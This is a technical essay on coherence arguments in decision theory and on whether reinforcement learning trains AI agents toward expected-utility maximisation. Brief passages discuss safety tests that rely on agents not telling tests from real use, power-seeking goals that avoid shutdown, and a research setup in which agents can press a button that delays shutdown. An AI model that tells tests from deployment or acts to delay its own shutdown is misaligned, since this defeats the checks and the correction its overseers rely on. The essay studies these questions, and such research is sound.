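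Whether the best policy passes the test also depends on the weights. Another approach divides each possible journey's original probability equally among its junctions. The driver leaves at the first exit with probability 1/3 and otherwise reaches both junctions, so his belief that he is at the first is 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. Continuing then scores 5/3 and exiting only 4/3, so the best policy, which sometimes exits, fails the test.

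Piccione and Rubinstein consider both kinds of belief reasonable, but they show that the second can lead an agent to lose money. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent visits a place once, on heads, or twice, on tails, and the agent cannot tell the visits apart. At each visit, someone offers a bet that pays $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. An agent that divides each journey's probability among its visits still gives heads a probability of 1/2, so it accepts every time. It gains $1.10 on heads but loses $2 on tails, an average loss of 45 cents. An agent that weights visits by how often they occur gives heads a probability of 1/3 and refuses. This is a weaker objection than a money pump because the loss is not guaranteed, but it favours the weights under which the best policy also looks best at each step.

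Another dispute is about what the driver can change. If he thinks he can reset his probability of continuing for this junction and any later one, then beliefs of 3/5 and 2/5 lead him to lower that probability from 2/3 to 1/3. But the change would alter his beliefs about where he is, and so the probability he prefers. The only policy he would not revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19 instead of 1.33. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry argue that the example contains no paradox, because a driver at one junction can determine only what he does there.

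Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* that this assumption is possible but is not the only correct one. The driver will be in identical circumstances at the next junction, so he may reasonably take a change of mind now as evidence that he will change it there too. The best policy exits with probability 1/3 under either assumption, so the disagreement is only about which test at the junction gives the same answer.

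Designers may deliberately build AI agents that forget. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of safety tests in simulated environments, which work only if the agent cannot tell a test from real use or remember whether it has been tested before. It also mentions a medical system that must delete what it learned about unsuitable blood donors. Such agents face a version of the driver's problem with many more decision points.

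Finding the best policy in these problems is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A step-level test is easier to work with. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) shows that a policy passes this test exactly when it satisfies the standard first-order conditions for a maximum, and *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) shows that at least one such policy always exists. Tewolde and colleagues compared methods on 61 problems. A commercial program that searches for the best policy solved only tiny ones, while methods that search for a policy passing the test could handle much larger ones.

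These methods may not find the best policy. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, an agent chooses left or right twice and forgets its first choice. Choosing right both times is best, but choosing left both times also satisfies the constraint, because changing either choice alone gives a worse result. An agent with limited computing power could therefore satisfy the constraint at every step and still have a poor policy.

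### When probabilities are not single numbers

Some agents use a set of probabilities and judge a policy by its lowest expected value across the set. For these agents, the best policy can conflict with what looks best at a later step, as Ellsberg's urn shows. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Suppose one ball is drawn, and the agent wins $100 if it is yellow. Otherwise, the agent learns that the ball is not yellow and bets $100 on red or black.

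| Policy if the ball is not yellow | Lowest chance of winning, before the draw | Lowest chance of winning, after learning "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on black | 2/3 | 0 |
| Bet on red | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Before the draw, betting on black is safer, because black and yellow together always make up 60 of the 90 balls. After the agent learns the ball is not yellow, the worst case for black is that the urn contained no black balls, so the agent prefers red.

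A condition called rectangularity, which Epstein and Schneider introduced in 2003, rules out such reversals. A set of probabilities is rectangular if we can take the chances of each observation from one member of the set, take the chances of what follows from other members, and always get another member. The worst case then splits in the same way as expected utility:

lowest value of a policy = lowest, over the possible chances of each observation, of Σ P(*o*) × lowest value after *o*.

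Each act again affects only one term, so the best policy is also best after every observation that has a positive chance under the whole set.

The set for Ellsberg's urn is not rectangular. If all 60 unknown balls are yellow, the chance of "not yellow" is 1/3. If all 60 are black, the chance of red given "not yellow" is also 1/3. Multiplying the two gives red a probability of 1/9, although the agent knows that it is 1/3. The agent could become consistent by adding all such combinations to its set. It would then plan to bet on red and do so. But it would also judge that a bet on black or yellow might have no chance of winning, even though it knows the chance is 2/3.

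This problem is common among agents that learn. In *The Price of Relearning*, Yanç (2026) points out that a fixed but unknown quantity generally produces a set that is not rectangular. For example, if a coin has the same unknown bias on every toss, any bias assumed for the first toss must also apply to the second, whereas a rectangular set would allow a different bias for each.

Yanç also identifies a reversal that occurs when an agent rebuilds its set of probabilities as data arrive, instead of updating each member. Suppose demand for a product is either high or low, and the agent gives high demand a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. It then sees a signal that has a 0.8 chance of appearing if demand is high and 0.2 if it is low. Updating each probability would give a range from about 0.63 to 0.90, but the agent instead makes a new estimate of 0.7 to 0.9. It can take 0.3 for certain or a gamble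 that pays 1 if demand is high and loses 1 if it is low.

| Range of probabilities after the signal | Lowest expected value of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Updated, 0.63 to 0.90 | 0.26 | Take 0.3 |
| Rebuilt, 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.4 | Gamble |

The agent plans to take the sure payment but then gambles, even though it handles the evidence sensibly at each stage. The signal multiplies the odds of high demand by four for every probability in the range, so the highest odds remain 5.4 times the lowest after updating. In the rebuilt range, they are only 3.9 times the lowest. Yanç proves that if evidence can have any strength, a rule for rebuilding the range must keep this ratio fixed to agree with updating every time. An agent that narrows the ratio as it gathers data will therefore sometimes judge its earlier plans by a different standard than it used to make them.

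Lim and Park find a similar conflict in a common statistical method. Minimax regret picks the rule with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much worse the rule does on average than the best choice would. In their example, taken from earlier work by Stoye, a coin toss assigns each of 1,100 people to an old or a new treatment. The old treatment succeeds for 550 of 1,000 people, and the new one for 99 of 100. For this design, the minimax-regret rule picks the treatment with the higher number of successes minus failures. The old treatment scores 550 − 450 = 100 and the new one 99 − 1 = 98, so the rule picks the old treatment, even though it succeeded for 55% of people and the new one for 99%.

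The rule is still optimal before the data arrive. Fair coin tosses would almost never divide 1,100 people this unevenly, so what the rule does with such data hardly affects its average performance. Optimality doesn't constrain what a policy does in situations it never reaches, and a worst-case criterion can lead to odd choices in situations the policy hardly ever reaches. Conflicts can also arise without unlikely data. In simulations with 1,000 people, Lim and Park found that the rule disagreed with an ordinary significance test fairly often when success rates were close to 0 or 1.

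The minimax rule does satisfy one constraint at each step. Lim and Park prove that after any data with a positive chance of occurring under the rule, its choice is best for a particular set of initial probabilities, updated in the usual way. These probabilities come from the problem and need not match anyone's beliefs. In the treatment example, they assign probability 1 to a difference of about 0.023 between the two success rates, while the data suggest a difference of 0.44. An observer could find probabilities that fit all the rule's choices in one problem, but could not use them to predict its choices in another.

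Lim and Park propose criteria that avoid the conflict. The agent forms a single forecast of which data it will see and decides in advance which set of probabilities it will use after each possible result. It evaluates a rule by finding the worst case after each result and averaging these worst cases using the forecast. Since each worst case depends only on the choice made after that result, the best rule before the data arrive is also best afterwards. However, the agent gives up the original guarantee about the worst case over all possible success rates.

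The following table lists the constraint that remains on single steps of the best policy in each case.

| Condition | Constraint at each step |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, perfect recall, and a world that responds only to acts | The rest of the policy is best from every situation reached with positive probability |
| The policy never reaches the situation | None |
| Others respond smoothly to the policy | Shifting a little probability to another act brings no gain, counting the effect on others' behaviour |
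| Others' behaviour jumps when the policy changes slightly | No way of scoring single acts always agrees with the best policy |
| The agent forgets | Changing one act brings no gain if the rest of the policy stays fixed and each point has the probability of reaching it as its weight |
| A rectangular set of probabilities, judged by the worst case | The act is best by the updated set, after any observation with a positive chance under the whole set |
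| Minimax regret over all possible states | The act is best for one set of initial probabilities, which changes with the problem |
| The agent rebuilds its set of probabilities | The act is best by the updated version of the old set if that set was rectangular, but may not be by the rebuilt one |

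## Do the constraints rule out any behaviour we could observe?

The constraints on single steps apply to an agent whose outcomes and preferences we already know, but someone watching an AI system sees only what it does. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that whatever a system does, it maximises some utility function. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* presents this as the first of two premises in his argument. The second is that some behaviour has no goal, so a system may maximise a utility function without pursuing a goal.

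### A utility function for every history

We can prove the first premise by giving a value of 1 to the complete history of what a system did and what happened to it, and a value of 0 to every other history. The system got the highest value available, so it maximised this function. The agent with cyclic preferences, which paid three cents to end up with C again, maximised a function that gives value only to making those three swaps at those prices. The same is true of a robot that twitches because its motors are connected to a random number generator, with its own history given the value of 1.

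The construction also works under uncertainty. If a run has a fixed number of steps, we can assign the agent a utility of 1 for each step at which it does what its policy prescribes given the history so far, and 0 for each step at which it does anything else. Following the policy then yields the maximum total utility whatever chance events occur, so it maximises expected utility for any probabilities. This holds for any policy, including those of the resolute agents in earlier sections.

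AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also concludes that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence. It gives the hypothetical example of an airline that boasts of having money-pumped a passenger, because the passenger flew out and back and ended up at home with less money. But the passenger wanted the trip, so they have lost nothing by their own standards.

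A utility function built this way is useless for prediction, because we have to see the behaviour before we can write the function. Two such functions can both assign the highest utility to everything a system has done so far but imply different next actions. This kind of function also doesn't support Omohundro's predictions, since more resources would not help the twitching robot twitch exactly as it did. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. To find such a connection, we have to limit what the agent can value.

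### Redescribing outcomes

A milder version of the same move changes the description of a few outcomes. On the earlier scale, where winning nothing has a utility of 0 and $5 million has a utility of 1, the common Allais preferences require the utility of $1 million, *x*, to be both above 0.9 and below 0.9. But winning nothing may feel worse to someone who has just turned down a certain million. If we count this as a separate outcome with a utility of −1, preferring the certain million to a 90% chance of $5 million requires only that

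*x* > 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

The other preference still requires *x* to be below 0.9, so 0.85 fits both, and the person is coherent after all.

Observed choices can still contradict this explanation if we apply it consistently. With these numbers, the person should give up the certain million once the chance of $5 million exceeds 92.5%. If they refuse a 95% chance, we can assume a stronger disappointment, but no single level of disappointment fits someone who refuses a 95% chance and accepts a 91% chance. The explanation fits any behaviour only if we may invent a new kind of disappointment for every choice, which amounts to Shah's construction.

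### When only the final state has value

Suppose instead that only the agent's final location matters. The agent is in one of three rooms, A, B or C, and has one move left. It can stay or go to either of the other rooms, and no chance is involved. The table lists some of its possible policies and the condition the rooms' values must satisfy for each to be optimal.

| Final room when starting in A, B and C | What the values must satisfy |
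|---|---|
| B, B, B | B is at least as good as A and C |
| A, A, C | A and C are equally good, and at least as good as B |
| A, B, C | All three are equally good |
| B, C, A | All three are equally good |

The agent in the third row always stays put. It stays in A when it could move to B, and in B when it could move to A, so each must be at least as good as the other. The same reasoning applies to C. Only uniform values fit this behaviour, but they make every policy optimal, so they don't explain why the agent stays put.

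The result extends to any finite number of states and moves, as long as nothing is random and only the final state has value. From each starting point, the final state the agent reaches must be at least as good as every other final state it could have reached. If these comparisons form a loop, all the states in the loop must be equally good. A policy therefore forces all final states to have equal value exactly when chains of these comparisons lead from every final state to every other.

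This test rules out some behaviour, but not much. Of the 27 policies in the three-room example, only the six that end in a different room for each starting room fail. With ten rooms, fewer than 0.04% of policies fail, because a policy chosen at random nearly always leaves some room unvisited, and we can call that room worse than the rest. Under the stronger assumption that no two rooms are equally good, only three of the 27 policies pass, each of which ends in the same room wherever it starts.

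Watching one run would not be enough, because an agent that starts in A and stays there may simply like A best. We can find out only by starting it somewhere else. Failing the test shows only that the agent is not steering towards a final state that it prefers. The agent may not be making a mistake, since moving may take effort, or it may care about what happens along the way.

### Values of successive states

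Some AI systems store an estimate of how good each state is for reaching their goal, and choose the move that leads to the highest number. If only the final state has value and nothing is left to chance, these numbers must satisfy a simple condition, a form of the Bellman equation:

V(*s*, *t*) = highest V(*s*′, *t* + 1) among the states *s*′ that the agent can reach next.

Here V(*s*, *t*) is the value of being in state *s* at time *t*. Suppose a robot in the workshop at noon can be in the garden or the library at one o'clock, and these have stored values of 5 and 8. The workshop's value at noon must then be 8. If its stored value is 6, we can tell from these three numbers that the values are inconsistent, without knowing the robot's final goal. That goal fixes the values at the last moment. At every earlier moment, a state's value must equal the highest value among the states the robot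 can reach next, whatever the goal is.

If the robot may also receive a reward for each move, the condition becomes

V(*s*, *t*) = highest [reward for the move + V(*s*′, *t* + 1)].

A reward of −2 for walking to the library and 0 for walking to the garden would explain the stored 6. The totals are then 8 − 2 = 6 for the library and 5 for the garden, so the highest is 6, as required. We can choose such rewards for any set of stored numbers, so no set can fail. Some restrictions on the rewards would make failure possible. For example, if every move had to have the same negative reward, a robot that took a long way round to the same place would fail.

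Most observers cannot read a system's stored values, but they can check whether any values would fit its policy. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) describes this as Wentworth's definition of long-term coherence. A policy is coherent in this sense if some set of values fits it and satisfies the Bellman equation with no payoff before the end. Suppose that at a given moment an agent would move to B if it were in A, and to A if it were in B, even though it could stay in either. Its policy is coherent only if A and B are equally good.

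The condition assigns each state a single value, regardless of what else might have happened. When outcomes depend on chance, this amounts to assuming separability. The mean-minus-variance agent can fail the test without wasting anything, because its choice after tails depends on what heads would have paid. Failing such a test is therefore weaker evidence of incompetence than following a dominated policy.

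### Measuring coherence by degrees

*Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (Xu, Ngo and Soto, 2024) measures how typical a policy is of policies that fit some goal, instead of testing whether it fits one. The paper compares two ways of producing a policy. The first is to pick a reward function at random and then pick a policy that is optimal for it. The second is to pick a policy at random from all possible policies. A policy's coherence is its probability under the first method divided by its probability under the second.

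In the three-room example, if we give each final room a random value, ties almost never happen, so the optimal policy always leads to the same room. Each of the three policies that do this has a 1/3 probability of being optimal, compared with a 1/27 probability of being picked at random from all 27, so its coherence is 9. The other 24 policies score 0. But if we give a separate random reward to each of the nine possible moves, the best move from one room doesn't depend on the best move from another, so all 27 policies are equally likely to be optimal and each scores 1. How coherent a policy looks therefore depends on what we allow to have value.

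Calculating these probabilities directly is impractical in larger environments, so Xu, Ngo and Soto trained a classifier to guess which method produced a policy. If it gives the first method a probability of 0.8, the estimated coherence is 0.8/0.2 = 4. They generated 10,000 environments with ten states and four actions, in which the agent could always stay where it was. They assigned rewards to randomly selected moves and assumed that the agent valued later rewards slightly less than earlier ones. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in one state indefinitely. Policies that were optimal for some reward function stayed put less often than random ones, and tended to pass through states with more ways out.

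These clues depend on the environment. When Xu, Ngo and Soto randomised the chances of moving from each state to every other, the optimal policies for 10,000 random reward functions were spread almost evenly, with the most common one appearing between one and three times. If these environments were the same size as the others, there were over a million possible policies, so 10,000 draws could not reveal moderate differences in how often each was optimal. Still, the measure gave little basis for telling policies apart. The clues also depend on the choice of rewards. If only one move carries a reward, many policies score 0 because they are not optimal for any such reward function.

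*Measuring Coherence and Goal Directedness in RL Policies* extends the method to more realistic environments, where it can no longer sample uniformly from the optimal policies. According to the paper, different ways of sampling also measure slightly different things. We can therefore use a score to compare policies within one environment and under one sampling method, but we can infer little from it about an agent in general.

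### Tests on a finite number of choices

Andrews proposes three tests for language models. Each needs only a finite number of answers or choices and gives a score as well as a pass or fail.

The test of stated probabilities asks how much a bettor could be certain to win. If Π(*ω*) is the bettor's profit in state *ω*, the score is

L(*p*) = highest, over all sets of stakes adding up to at most £1, of the lowest Π(*ω*),

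where positive and negative stakes both count towards the £1. A score of 0 means that the agent's probabilities are consistent. The agent in the earlier horse race lost 10p on three £1 tickets, which is about 3.3p per pound staked, and no other stakes guarantee the bettor more. The score also measures how far the numbers are from being consistent. Changing that agent's probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7 by 1/30 each, to about 0.467, 0.267 and 0.733, is just enough to remove the conflict.

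The test of preferences looks at what an agent buys when prices change. Suppose it buys fruit on two days.

| Day | Price of an apple | Price of an orange | Purchase | Cost | Cost of the other day's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £1 | £2 | 2 apples, 4 oranges | £10 | £8 |
| Tuesday | £2 | £1 | 4 apples, 2 oranges | £10 | £8 |

On Monday, the agent could have bought Tuesday's fruit and kept £2, so its choice suggests that it prefers Monday's fruit. On Tuesday, its choice suggests the opposite. If more fruit is always better, no utility function over bundles of fruit fits both purchases. The agent has also wasted money, because swapping the two purchases would have given it the same six apples and six oranges for £4 less.

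The general condition is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. We say that one purchase beats another if the agent could have afforded the second when it made the first. The axiom fails if a chain of such comparisons leads from purchase A to purchase B, but the agent made purchase B when A would have cost less. Sydney Afriat proved that purchases satisfy the axiom if and only if they fit some utility function that rises with every good.

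Andrews scores a failure with Afriat's efficiency index. We count a comparison only if the alternative cost no more than a fraction *e* of what the agent spent, and find the largest *e* at which the contradictions disappear. In the fruit example, the alternatives cost 80% of the agent's spending, so the index is 0.8. If an alternative costs exactly as much as the chosen purchase, the index can be 1 even though the axiom fails. Andrews proves that drawing prices independently at random avoids this, as long as the agent always spends its whole budget.

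An agent can have consistent probabilities and pass the fruit test but still fail to combine its beliefs with its preferences. In the joint test, the agent therefore divides money between tickets that pay £1 in different states of the world. Suppose it receives two offers of tickets on whether it will rain tomorrow, and can buy fractions of a ticket.

| Budget | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Purchase |
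|---|---|---|---|
| £2.40 | 60p | 30p | 3 rain, 2 dry |
| £5.10 | 30p | 60p | 5 rain, 6 dry |

These purchases pass the revealed-preference test, because the agent could not have afforded the second purchase with the first budget. But in the first case it buys more rain tickets than dry-weather tickets, although rain tickets cost twice as much. If extra money is worth less to it the more it has, it must consider rain at least twice as likely as dry weather. In the second case, by the same reasoning, it must consider dry weather at least twice as likely as rain.

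The general test, which Echenique and Saito published in 2015, pairs larger payoffs with smaller ones. Each state and each offer must appear equally often among the larger and the smaller payoffs, so that the agent's probabilities and budgets cancel out. We then divide the price of each larger payoff by the price of the smaller one it is paired with, and the product of these ratios must not exceed 1. Here we pair 3 with 2 and 6 with 5, and the product is (60/30) × (60/30) = 4, so the test fails. Andrews's score is the largest *e* for which the test passes when we multiply every larger payoff by *e*. Here it is 5/6, because 6 × 5/6 is no longer more than 5.

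The joint test assumes that the agent does not seek risk. An agent that values extra money more as it gets richer can therefore fail the test while maximising expected utility. An agent that dislikes unknown odds can also fail. Andrews considers this dislike reasonable in some settings and points to weaker tests that allow for it.

### What has to be fixed before an agent can fail

The fruit buyer could crave oranges only on Mondays, and if an orange on Monday and an orange on Tuesday are different goods, the two purchases are consistent. The test works only because we decided beforehand that they are the same good and that the buyer's tastes do not change in between. Andrews makes such a decision when he recommends giving a language model one role for each batch of questions, since a forecaster and a shopper need not agree. He also counts it as a violation if the model answers differently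 when the same problem is reworded, so the wording cannot be treated as part of the outcome.

The choices must also be able to conflict. If prices are the same on both days and only the budget changes, any purchases that use up the budget will pass the revealed-preference test, so passing is no evidence that the agent is consistent. Testers need to vary prices so that each day's budget allows some purchases the other doesn't, just as an observer of the three rooms needs to see more than one starting point.

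These decisions do not make the tests arbitrary. A company that deploys an AI system to buy supplies can judge it by the total amount of fruit, and by that standard the extra £4 is a real loss. But as with Thorstad's coins, the standard comes from the company, not from the system's own preferences.

### What passing leaves open

An agent that passes every test may still have any of many different goals. The fruit buyer would pass if it swapped its two purchases, but an agent that likes apples much more than oranges, or the reverse, could buy the same amounts at these prices and also pass. Andrews notes that an agent's probabilities and utilities "could be terrible" even if it satisfies all the axioms. Observing more choices narrows the possibilities, but a finite number of choices never narrows them to one utility function.

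Even if we know an agent's goal, we may not be able to predict its choice in a new situation, because it may expect different results than we do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives a condition under which we can still rule out a choice. Suppose a warehouse robot chooses between two routes, and we start keeping a door open that used to be open only some of the time. Past trips show how well each route works when the door happens to be open, but not how well it would have worked on the other trips if someone had opened the door. The robot could believe anything about those other trips that fits the data. We can rule out the second route only if the first is better even when we assume the worst about the first and the best about the second.

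Suppose the robot's utility ranges from 0 to 1, and averages 0.8 on the first route and 0.3 on the second when the door is open.

| Share of past trips with the door open | Lowest value of the first route | Highest value of the second route | Can we rule out the second route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.37 | Yes |
| 50% | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.65 | No |

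If the robot only approximately maximises expected utility, and reliably avoids an option only when it is worse by more than some amount λ, we can rule out a route only if the gap also exceeds λ. With λ = 0.4, the gap of 0.35 in the first row is too small, so we can no longer rule out either route.

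## Does training push agents towards these constraints?

A tester sees only a system's choices, but its developers also know how they trained it. In reinforcement learning, a system acts many times and receives a numerical reward for the results, and a training program adjusts it to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. If this process removed incoherence, we could expect a trained agent to satisfy the constraints even in situations nobody has tested.

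The training program tries to raise the policy's expected total reward,

J = Σ P(run) × R(run),

where the sum covers every possible run, P(run) is the run's probability under the policy, and R(run) is its total reward. These probabilities also depend on the situations that developers include in training. The formula is expected utility with total reward as the utility, and it scores a whole policy ex ante.

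### Where the pressure falls

Suppose the system can reach situation S at most once in a run. There it takes act *a* with probability *p* and act *b* otherwise. We can split J as we earlier split expected utility:

J = contribution of runs that miss S + P(reaching S) × [*p* × Q(*a*) + (1 − *p*) × Q(*b*)].

Here Q(*a*) is the expected total reward of a run that reaches S and continues with *a*. If *p* rises slightly, J changes at the rate

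P(reaching S) × [Q(*a*) − Q(*b*)].

The policy-gradient theorem extends this to a system with many adjustable parameters, θ:

∇J = Σ *d*(*s*) × Σ ∇π(*a*|*s*) × Q(*s*, *a*).

The first sum is over situations and the second is over acts. Here *d*(*s*) is the expected number of visits to situation *s* in a run, π(*a*|*s*) is the probability of act *a* there, Q(*s*, *a*) is the expected reward from then on, and ∇ is the rate of change with respect to each parameter. Training therefore pushes on a choice in proportion to how often its situation occurs, as these invented figures for a purchasing system show.

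| Situation | Share of runs | Extra reward from the better act | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine order | 80% | 1 | 0.8 |
| Rare auction | 0.1% | 50 | 0.05 |
| Money pump that nobody offers | 0 | Any amount | 0 |

When training settles, no small change of this kind should bring a gain. This is the step-level constraint from the earlier discussion of forgetful agents, and it has the same weakness, which is that a policy can satisfy it without being the best one. In many systems, training also pushes less strongly towards an act as the probability of that act approaches zero, so a system that almost never tries the better act may never learn to take it.

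A neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so training on routine orders can change how a system responds to a money pump. The change may remove a weakness or create one, and training doesn't correct it because it gives no reward for responses to money pumps.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) applies similar reasoning to goals. A goal is compatible with training if it assigns the right rewards to the states that occurred in training, whatever it assigns to other states. Suppose one such goal leads an agent to shut down in a new situation. We can create a different goal by swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. If neither state occurred in training, the new goal fits the training rewards equally well.

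### From the objective to the agent

To conclude from this that a trained system is coherent, we need to show that the training objective has expected-utility form, that the trained policy comes close to maximising it, and that the system has that objective as its own preference.

The claim about form is true of ordinary reinforcement learning by construction, though developers can choose other objectives. Whether a policy comes close to the maximum is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the amount of training, the size of the system and how closely new situations resemble those it was trained on.

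The claim about the system's own preference is the hardest to establish. Thornley notes that an agent may learn the wrong lesson even from correct rewards, and that developers cannot yet check which lesson it has learned. For example, a purchasing system rewarded for cheap orders could learn to prefer low prices or a supplier that happened to be cheap throughout training. Both preferences earn the same rewards in training but lead to different orders once the supplier raises its prices. The system might be coherent with either preference, so this failure mainly affects predictions about what it will pursue.

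### Which goals fit a reward?

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out what conditions a goal must meet for this to be true. It starts with preferences between lotteries over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions.

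Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms give a utility *u* for each history. We could then define the reward for a step as the increase in utility it brings, but that reward might depend on everything that happened before. A fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, makes the reward depend only on the latest step. It requires that putting the same step *t* before two histories, A and B, multiply the strength of the preference between them by a discount γ(*t*) between 0 and 1:

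*u*(*t* then A) − *u*(*t* then B) = γ(*t*) × [*u*(A) − *u*(B)].

Moving the terms for A to one side and those for B to the other gives

*u*(*t* then A) − γ(*t*) × *u*(A) = *u*(*t* then B) − γ(*t*) × *u*(B).

The left side mentions only A and the right side only B, so both must equal a number that depends on *t* alone. That number is the reward, *r*(*t*), and for any history *h*,

*u*(*t* then *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) × *u*(*h*).

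Suppose a day at the beach has utility 10, a day at the museum has utility 4, and a train journey has a reward of −1 and a discount of 0.9. If the journey comes first, the beach is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 and the museum is worth −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6. The gap shrinks from 6 to 5.4, but the beach is still better.

Bowling and colleagues also prove that if γ may exceed 1, the fifth axiom is equivalent, given the other four, to a "memoryless" condition introduced in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022). Under this condition, putting the same step before two lotteries never changes which one the agent prefers. Separability requires that neither what has already happened nor what might have happened instead affects which continuation is better. The memoryless condition covers the first part, and independence covers the second.

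An ordinary reward function thus has separability built in. If a system trained on one satisfies separability, this reflects the developers' choice of objective and doesn't show that a competent agent must satisfy it.

The five axioms still allow a wider range of objectives than most training uses. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the discount in such results can vary from step to step, while standard training keeps it constant. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that a plain sum of rewards requires a stronger condition on preferences.

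According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a single reward cannot encode goals that involve incomparable options. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for lexicographic rewards, which put one kind of reward ahead of another whatever the amounts. An agent with such priorities violates the continuity axiom.

### Goals that violate independence

Developers often want a system to do as much as possible within some limit. For example, they might want a delivery robot to make as many deliveries as it can while causing at most 1 unit of damage on average. Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on an average can violate independence.

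| Option | Average deliveries | Average damage | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful route | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| Fast route | 10 | 2 | No |
| Half chance of the careful route, otherwise stay in | 2.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Half chance of the fast route, otherwise stay in | 5 | 1 | Yes |

Under this goal, the careful route ranks above the fast one, but the fast route ranks higher when each is mixed with the same chance that the robot stays in. Training that enforces the limit therefore pushes the robot towards choices that no single utility function over deliveries and damage can fit.

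Attitudes to risk have a similar effect. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the objective is the average total reward minus a large enough multiple of its variance, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. To follow this policy, the agent has to remember the first reward.

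Developers who worry about disasters may train an agent on tail risk, meaning its average result in some worst fraction of cases. Suppose that fraction is half. The agent first receives 0 or 10 on a fair coin flip, then chooses between a certain 4 and an even chance of 0 or 12.

| Second choice | Totals if the coin paid 0 | Totals if the coin paid 10 | Average of the worst half |
|---|---|---|---|
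| Always take the 4 | 4 | 14 | 4 |
| Always gamble | 0 or 12 | 10 or 22 | 5 |
| Take the 4 after 0, gamble after 10 | 4 | 10 or 22 | 4 |
| Gamble after 0, take the 4 after 10 | 0 or 12 | 14 | 6 |

Under the best policy, the agent gambles only after a first payment of 0, so it must keep track of its running total. If it could not observe the total, its best policy would be to gamble every time, which would score 5.

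A standard formula shows why the running total is enough. If the objective is the average of the worst fraction α, then

score = highest, over all numbers η, of η − (average shortfall of the total below η) / α.

For the best policy here, η can be any number from 12 to 14. If we fix it at 13, minimising the shortfall is the same as maximising the expected value of a utility function that rises with the total up to 13 and then stays flat. After a first payment of 0, the gamble is better, with an expected utility of 6 against 4 for the certain payment. After a first payment of 10, the certain payment is better, with 13 against 11.5 for the gamble. An agent that knows its total can therefore find each act of the best policy by ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

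No single value of η works for every problem. If the second choice were the only one, the certain 4 would score 4 and the gamble would score 0. Replacing each option with a 50% chance of that option and a 50% chance of 14 changes the scores to 4 and 6, which reverses the ranking and violates independence. An agent that forgot the coin and applied the objective afresh would always take the 4, and this policy scores 4 when evaluated from the start. Training on whole runs instead produces the behaviour of a resolute agent, as long as the agent can observe its running total.

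The objective also fails to penalize some waste. If the agent gave back 1 whenever its total was 14, the worst half of outcomes would still average 6, so training on this objective alone would not push the agent away from that dominated policy.

### Rewarding acts for their risk

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes training AI systems to obey absolute prohibitions, such as one on killing, that no benefit can outweigh. Almost every act carries some risk of killing, so he rounds the expected violation of a duty to the nearest multiple of some number. If the risk is small enough to round to zero, the system chooses by expected value.

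This rule violates the sure-thing principle. In Barrington's example, Ronnie points a revolver with 100 chambers, one of them loaded, at Amber. If the first chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger kills her but saves many other people; otherwise, it only frightens her. Ronnie should not pull the trigger if he knows the chamber is loaded, since he would certainly kill her, or if he knows it's empty, since he would frighten her for nothing. But if he doesn't know, he should pull it, provided that a 1% risk rounds to zero and enough lives are at stake.

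Barrington suggests training such an agent with a reward that depends on the risk it takes. The system would be penalised for prescribing a headache pill with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even if the patient recovered. Another option is to train one module to maximise reward and a second to veto its riskier proposals. He argues that the usual pressure towards maximising expected value would then disappear, because an agent that dropped its prohibitions would earn less reward.

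He is right about the reward, but an agent that maximises a reward for both outcomes and risks is still maximising an expected sum, so it hasn't left expected utility altogether. Its choices violate the sure-thing principle when we describe its options by their outcomes alone. The example shows that training pushes a system towards the developers' objective, which may depend on more than outcomes.

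### Training an agent to choose at random

Ordinary training also tends to produce complete preferences in the behavioural sense. Thornley explains that when an agent can always tell which state it is in, at least one optimal policy is deterministic, so an agent trained to the optimum may choose the same act every time it is in a given state. He proposes training preferential gaps between long and short runs by hiding some information from the agent.

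Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested this proposal. Their agents move around a small grid collecting coins. Each run ends after a fixed number of steps unless the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. The agent plays a series of identical runs and cannot tell which one it is in. In run *i*, a coin of value *c* earns a reward of

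λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*,

where λ is 0.9, *N* counts the earlier runs of the same length, *k* is the number of available lengths, and *m* is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. Repeating a length therefore lowers the reward.

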